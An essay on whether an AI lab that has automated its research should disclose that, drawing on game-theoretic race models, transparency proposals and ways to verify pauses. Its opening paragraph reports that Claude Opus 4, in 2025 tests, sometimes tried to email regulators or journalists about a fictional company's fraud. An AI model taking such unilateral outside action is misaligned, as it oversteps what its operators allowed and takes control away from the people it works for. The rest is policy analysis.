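The agents themselves might leak information. In tests that Anthropic described in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to email regulators or journalists when it found evidence of serious fraud at a fictional company. Developers can train this behaviour out or block the agents' access to email, and a lab with a secret would have strong reasons to do both.

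Human researchers settle a lot in conversation and leave no record of it, but a lab that wants to supervise thousands of AI agents has to log what they do. One employee with access to those logs could prove more than a hundred could from memory. An inspector with a legal right to read the logs would not need the company's invitation or an employee willing to risk disclosing them.

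## Would disclosure slow the race or speed it up?

A lab that cared how AI turned out for everyone would have to consider how its rivals would react to an announcement. They might cut back on safety to catch up, or the labs might manage to slow down together once they could see what the others were doing. Formal models support both outcomes, depending largely on whether the labs have the option of stopping.

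### Why knowing the gap can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster, which leaves every team with nothing.

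Success is worth 1 to the winning team, and its worth to the losing teams depends on what the paper calls enmity. At enmity 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, while at 0.5 it values a rival's success half as much as its own.

The table shows the chance of disaster that the paper's formulas give in three examples.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1, capability up to 2 | Five teams, enmity 1, capability up to 2 | Two teams, enmity 0.5, capability up to 0.5 |
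|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

With two teams at enmity 1, there is no risk of disaster under ignorance, because neither team gains by lowering its safety level. Each has an even chance of winning. Lowering its safety level by 0.1 would raise a team's chance by about 5 percentage points, but it would also add a 10% risk of disaster in the half of cases where that team wins, which cancels the gain.

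Once both teams can see the gap, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that knows only its own capability of 1.8 chooses a safety level of 0.9. If it learns that its rival is at 1.6, it drops to 0.2, because with any more caution it could lose to a rival that took no precautions. But if it learns that its rival is at 0.5, it can be completely safe and still win. Information therefore makes a lopsided race safer and a close one much more dangerous, and in this example the added danger outweighs the added safety on average.

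The effect doesn't hold in every case. With five teams, the race is already so dangerous that information hardly changes the risk, and in the last column, full information is safer than private knowledge.

The model also fits an announcement only loosely. It compares worlds in which every team has the same kind of information, whereas a lab that announced full automation would inform its rivals without learning anything about them. AI labs also already know a good deal about each other from released models. Most importantly, the teams in the model can't pause, negotiate or appeal to a government, so they can respond to information only by changing how reckless they are. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

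### Openness about what, and with what promises

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* distinguishes openness about science and code from openness about capabilities. This is close to the difference between disclosing how a lab automated AI research and disclosing that it has done so.

Openness about science and code worries him more, because it brings competitors closer together and can leave the leader unable to pause. Suppose a lab needs six months to make a finished system safe. With a year's lead, it can take the six months and still be ahead. If publishing its method cuts the lead to two months, it must either skip some of the safety work or let someone less careful overtake it. It faces the same choice if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

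Openness about capabilities could intensify the race, but it also helps society prepare, and Bostrom points out that this benefit doesn't require technical details. It would also help a government see when and where to take over a leading project. Publishing the science, by contrast, would make a takeover harder, because the knowledge would be spread among many groups.

Bostrom also suggests that labs will cooperate more readily if they expect to benefit from a rival's success, for example because they own shares in each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this means lower enmity. In the two-team example with capabilities up to 2, halving enmity cuts the risk under full information from 42% to 23%. That is lower than the 33% risk when teams keep their capabilities private and enmity stays at its full level. An announcement with a believable promise to share the gains could therefore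 make the race safer than silence.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also finds that the contest for the prize accounts for about 91% of the difference in risk between racing and full coordination. In its model, ending the contest cuts the chance of catastrophe to 12%. Making each firm take full account of the danger it creates for the others, while leaving the contest in place, cuts it only to 33%. These figures depend on an assumed amount of racing, so the comparison between them is more useful than their exact values.

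### When labs can stop

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what two firms would need in order to stop.

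In their model, each firm keeps improving its technology until it stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, that risk disappears and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes far beyond the point where the risk outweighs the gain. Suppose both have reached that point and one stops. The other then finds that a little more profit isn't worth the danger, so it stops too. The first firm can predict this, so it can stop without fear of being left behind.

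Problems arise when news spreads slowly. The table applies the paper's formulas to the paper's own illustrative figures, treating one period as a year. In this example, a year of racing carries a 63% chance of disaster. Values are in years of current profit.

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Both race forever | Stop first | Stop second | Stop together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
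| 20 years | 1.18 | 1.07 | 2.31 | 10 |
| 1 year | 1.18 | 4.68 | 6.88 | 10 |
| About 5 weeks | 1.18 | 8.90 | 9.53 | 10 |

If news takes 20 years to arrive, stopping first is worth less than racing forever, so both firms may race until disaster strikes. The threshold for the delay in this example is 15 years. With a shorter delay, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither firm would gain by changing alone).

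Each firm would still rather wait for the other to stop first. The firm that stops first freezes its technology, while its rival keeps improving, takes the first firm's profits and prolongs the risk. The rival gains extra development time before it learns of the stop. With a one-year delay, this advantage is worth about 2.2 years of profit.

Neither firm can sensibly wait for long, though. A firm that outlasts its rival gains only the progress it makes before the news arrives, and that gain shrinks as monitoring improves. With a five-week delay, it is worth only about 0.6 years of profit. But every month in which both firms hold out exposes both to disaster, however good the monitoring is. With precise monitoring, the expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the delay.

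Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that fear their rival is irrational and will never stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. With the same figures, if news takes more than about 28 months to arrive, the two may still manage to stop at the same moment, because waiting for proof would take too long. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, each firm prefers to wait for proof, so neither stops first and they race to disaster. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first is worth the risk. A modest improvement in transparency can therefore make things worse, though in this example only when each firm puts its rival's chance of being rational below about 12%.

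In *Import AI 468*, an issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concluded from the paper that a slowdown would require companies to share information about their development, and tools to verify it. That seems right, but the model assumes that the danger is great enough for firms to want to stop. In the example above, where a firm's profits grow by about 65% a year while its rival stands still, the firm would continue even after its rival had stopped if the yearly risk were below about 39%. If profits could grow tenfold a year, as Anthropic's revenue recently has, the yearly risk would have to reach about 90% before stopping was more profitable, for as long as that growth lasted. But the calculation counts only lost profits, and a lab that also cared about the people it might harm would stop at a lower risk.

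Firms in this model slow down because they learn that a rival has stopped, whereas a lab that announced full automation would be telling its rivals that it had sped up. Disclosure would help only if it were ongoing, so that the other labs could see when the leader slowed down.

### Hidden models and the temptation to cheat

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows firms to pause and resume, which is more realistic. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is danger only when the leading firm gets ahead of it. The firms can keep pace with safety research because each is deterred from going faster by the threat that the other would then race.

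Secrecy weakens this threat. Suppose firms see each other's models only six months after they are built, and safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development. A firm that broke the arrangement could race for six months before its rival noticed, and gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work.

How much delay the arrangement can survive depends on the danger. If we put the profit figures from one of the paper's examples into its formula, and assume that the risk is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety, the results are as follows:

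- below a yearly risk of about 39%, the firms can't keep pace with safety at any delay;
- at 45%, they can if the delay is no more than about one month;
- at 59%, they can if it is no more than about seven months;
- above 63%, they can at any delay.

Those figures are illustrative, but they show why delays in disclosure matter most when the danger is serious but not overwhelming. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an embedded evaluator such as METR. A lab might therefore accept disclosure out of self-interest, provided its rivals accept it too.

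### Three proposals

Proposals to make labs share more differ in who would learn what.

| Proposal | Would it reveal that research is automated? | Would it reveal how? | Who would learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports to government | Yes | Little or nothing | Officials |
| Access for rival labs to internal models | Probably, once rivals had used the model | Not directly | Researchers at rival labs |
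| Publication of all research | Yes | Almost entirely | Everyone |

**Confidential reports to government** would help rivals least, since rivals would learn nothing unless a report leaked. For the same reason, the reports alone would do little to slow the race. A lab can't match a rival's restraint if only an official knows about it, and the official might prefer to help the leader win. The best counterargument is that a government, unlike a lab, can limit every domestic lab at once. It could also tell the labs whether all of them were keeping to an agreed limit without sharing anyone's figures.

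Officials might also not know what to ask. A METR evaluator, writing on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, describes having to justify in advance why each piece of information METR wanted to share publicly was tightly connected to the risk under study. This left little room for open-ended questions. The evaluator's friend compared it to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. A legal power to inspect would help if the government hired people able to use it.

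**Access for rival labs**, which its supporters call internal model transparency, would require a lab that starts using a model internally to offer it to researchers at other labs. The aim is to make automating research less profitable. Suppose one lab has the best research agent and another has the best data on chemistry. Today the first lab can use its agent to overtake the second in chemistry. Under this rule, the second lab could use the same agent with its own better data, so the first would have less reason to race to build the agent.

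The strongest objection to disclosure is that it would immediately give lagging labs a better research tool. Total progress would probably speed up at first, and a slowdown would be harder to negotiate because more labs would be close to the front. Supporters reply that labs would invest less in research agents once they could no longer keep the benefit to themselves, and might wait for someone else to build them. This reply is only partly convincing, because labs also earn a lot from selling coding models and would still want to build better ones.

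Enforcement would be simpler than inspecting every data centre, since a regulator would only need to check that rivals received the same model as the lab's own staff. But a lab could offer a weakened version or charge a prohibitive price. Labs have resisted sharing even models they sell. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5.

**Publishing nearly all research** would require the most disclosure. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by forcing labs to be more transparent. Under its plan, the United States and China would jointly regulate AI development, and the labs would publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments as they worked. The trained models and some of the data would stay secret. Anyone could buy computing power in the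 research data centres and run the same kinds of experiments as the labs' staff.

Planned Obsolescence argues that disclosure would greatly simplify regulation. Outside scientists would not have to guess in advance which facts mattered, and competitors' researchers, who have the expertise and the motive, could point out violations as they happened. The post concedes that the world's most powerful companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

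Publication could also help a secret project that ignored the rules. The AI Futures Project accepts this but doubts that the alternatives would keep much hidden. It roughly guesses that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full publication, compared with 47% if auditors and researchers worked behind a security barrier and released only edited reports. Stopping people from leaving the secure sites or sending any information out might reduce the figure to 14%, but the public would then learn very little. Having to publish all their findings might also discourage labs from studying their own models' misbehaviour.

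Bostrom's warning that open science removes the option to pause would fully apply if one lab published everything on its own. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, a lab wouldn't need a lead to pause, because the US and Chinese governments would limit every lab's pace. But the two governments have no such agreement, so the plan offers little guidance to a lab that must decide soon what to announce.

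### Would the fact alone be enough?

The lab in the example could tell the public that it had automated its research, and how fast its models were improving, without explaining how it had done so. That would give governments enough warning to start preparing and the public enough to demand a say. But outsiders couldn't judge whether the work was safe without also knowing how the lab trained and supervised its agents.

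Keeping the method secret would also protect much of the lab's lead, and with it the option to pause that Bostrom wants a leader to have. But it wouldn't remove the danger that Armstrong and colleagues describe. In their model, teams never learn each other's methods, but knowing how close the race is makes them reckless. Just announcing success would give rivals some of that knowledge.

How strongly rivals reacted would depend on what they already believed. OpenAI and Anthropic are aiming for full automation, so neither would be surprised to learn that it is possible. But if they learned that a competitor had achieved it, they would know they were behind and might move chips and staff from safety to catching up. This seems most likely if they thought they were only a few months behind. The reaction could be larger in a country whose government had not taken automation seriously, since a state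 can commit new money and computing power.

Silence might not stop rivals from speeding up either. A lab that suspects its competitor of hiding a breakthrough may race just as hard as one that knows about the breakthrough, and it cannot tell whether the competitor later slows down.

The announcement would be least provocative if the lab also said what it would do next and let others check. For example, it could promise not to start training a successor before a certain date, and have an embedded evaluator confirm every month that it hadn't. Rivals would then learn of a pause within weeks. But even with monitoring that good, the lab would do better if a rival paused first instead. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement on pacing the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh describe them as urging the US government to support an international effort to build the tools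 for doing so. With such tools, a lab could make its pause conditional on its rivals pausing too, and check that they had.
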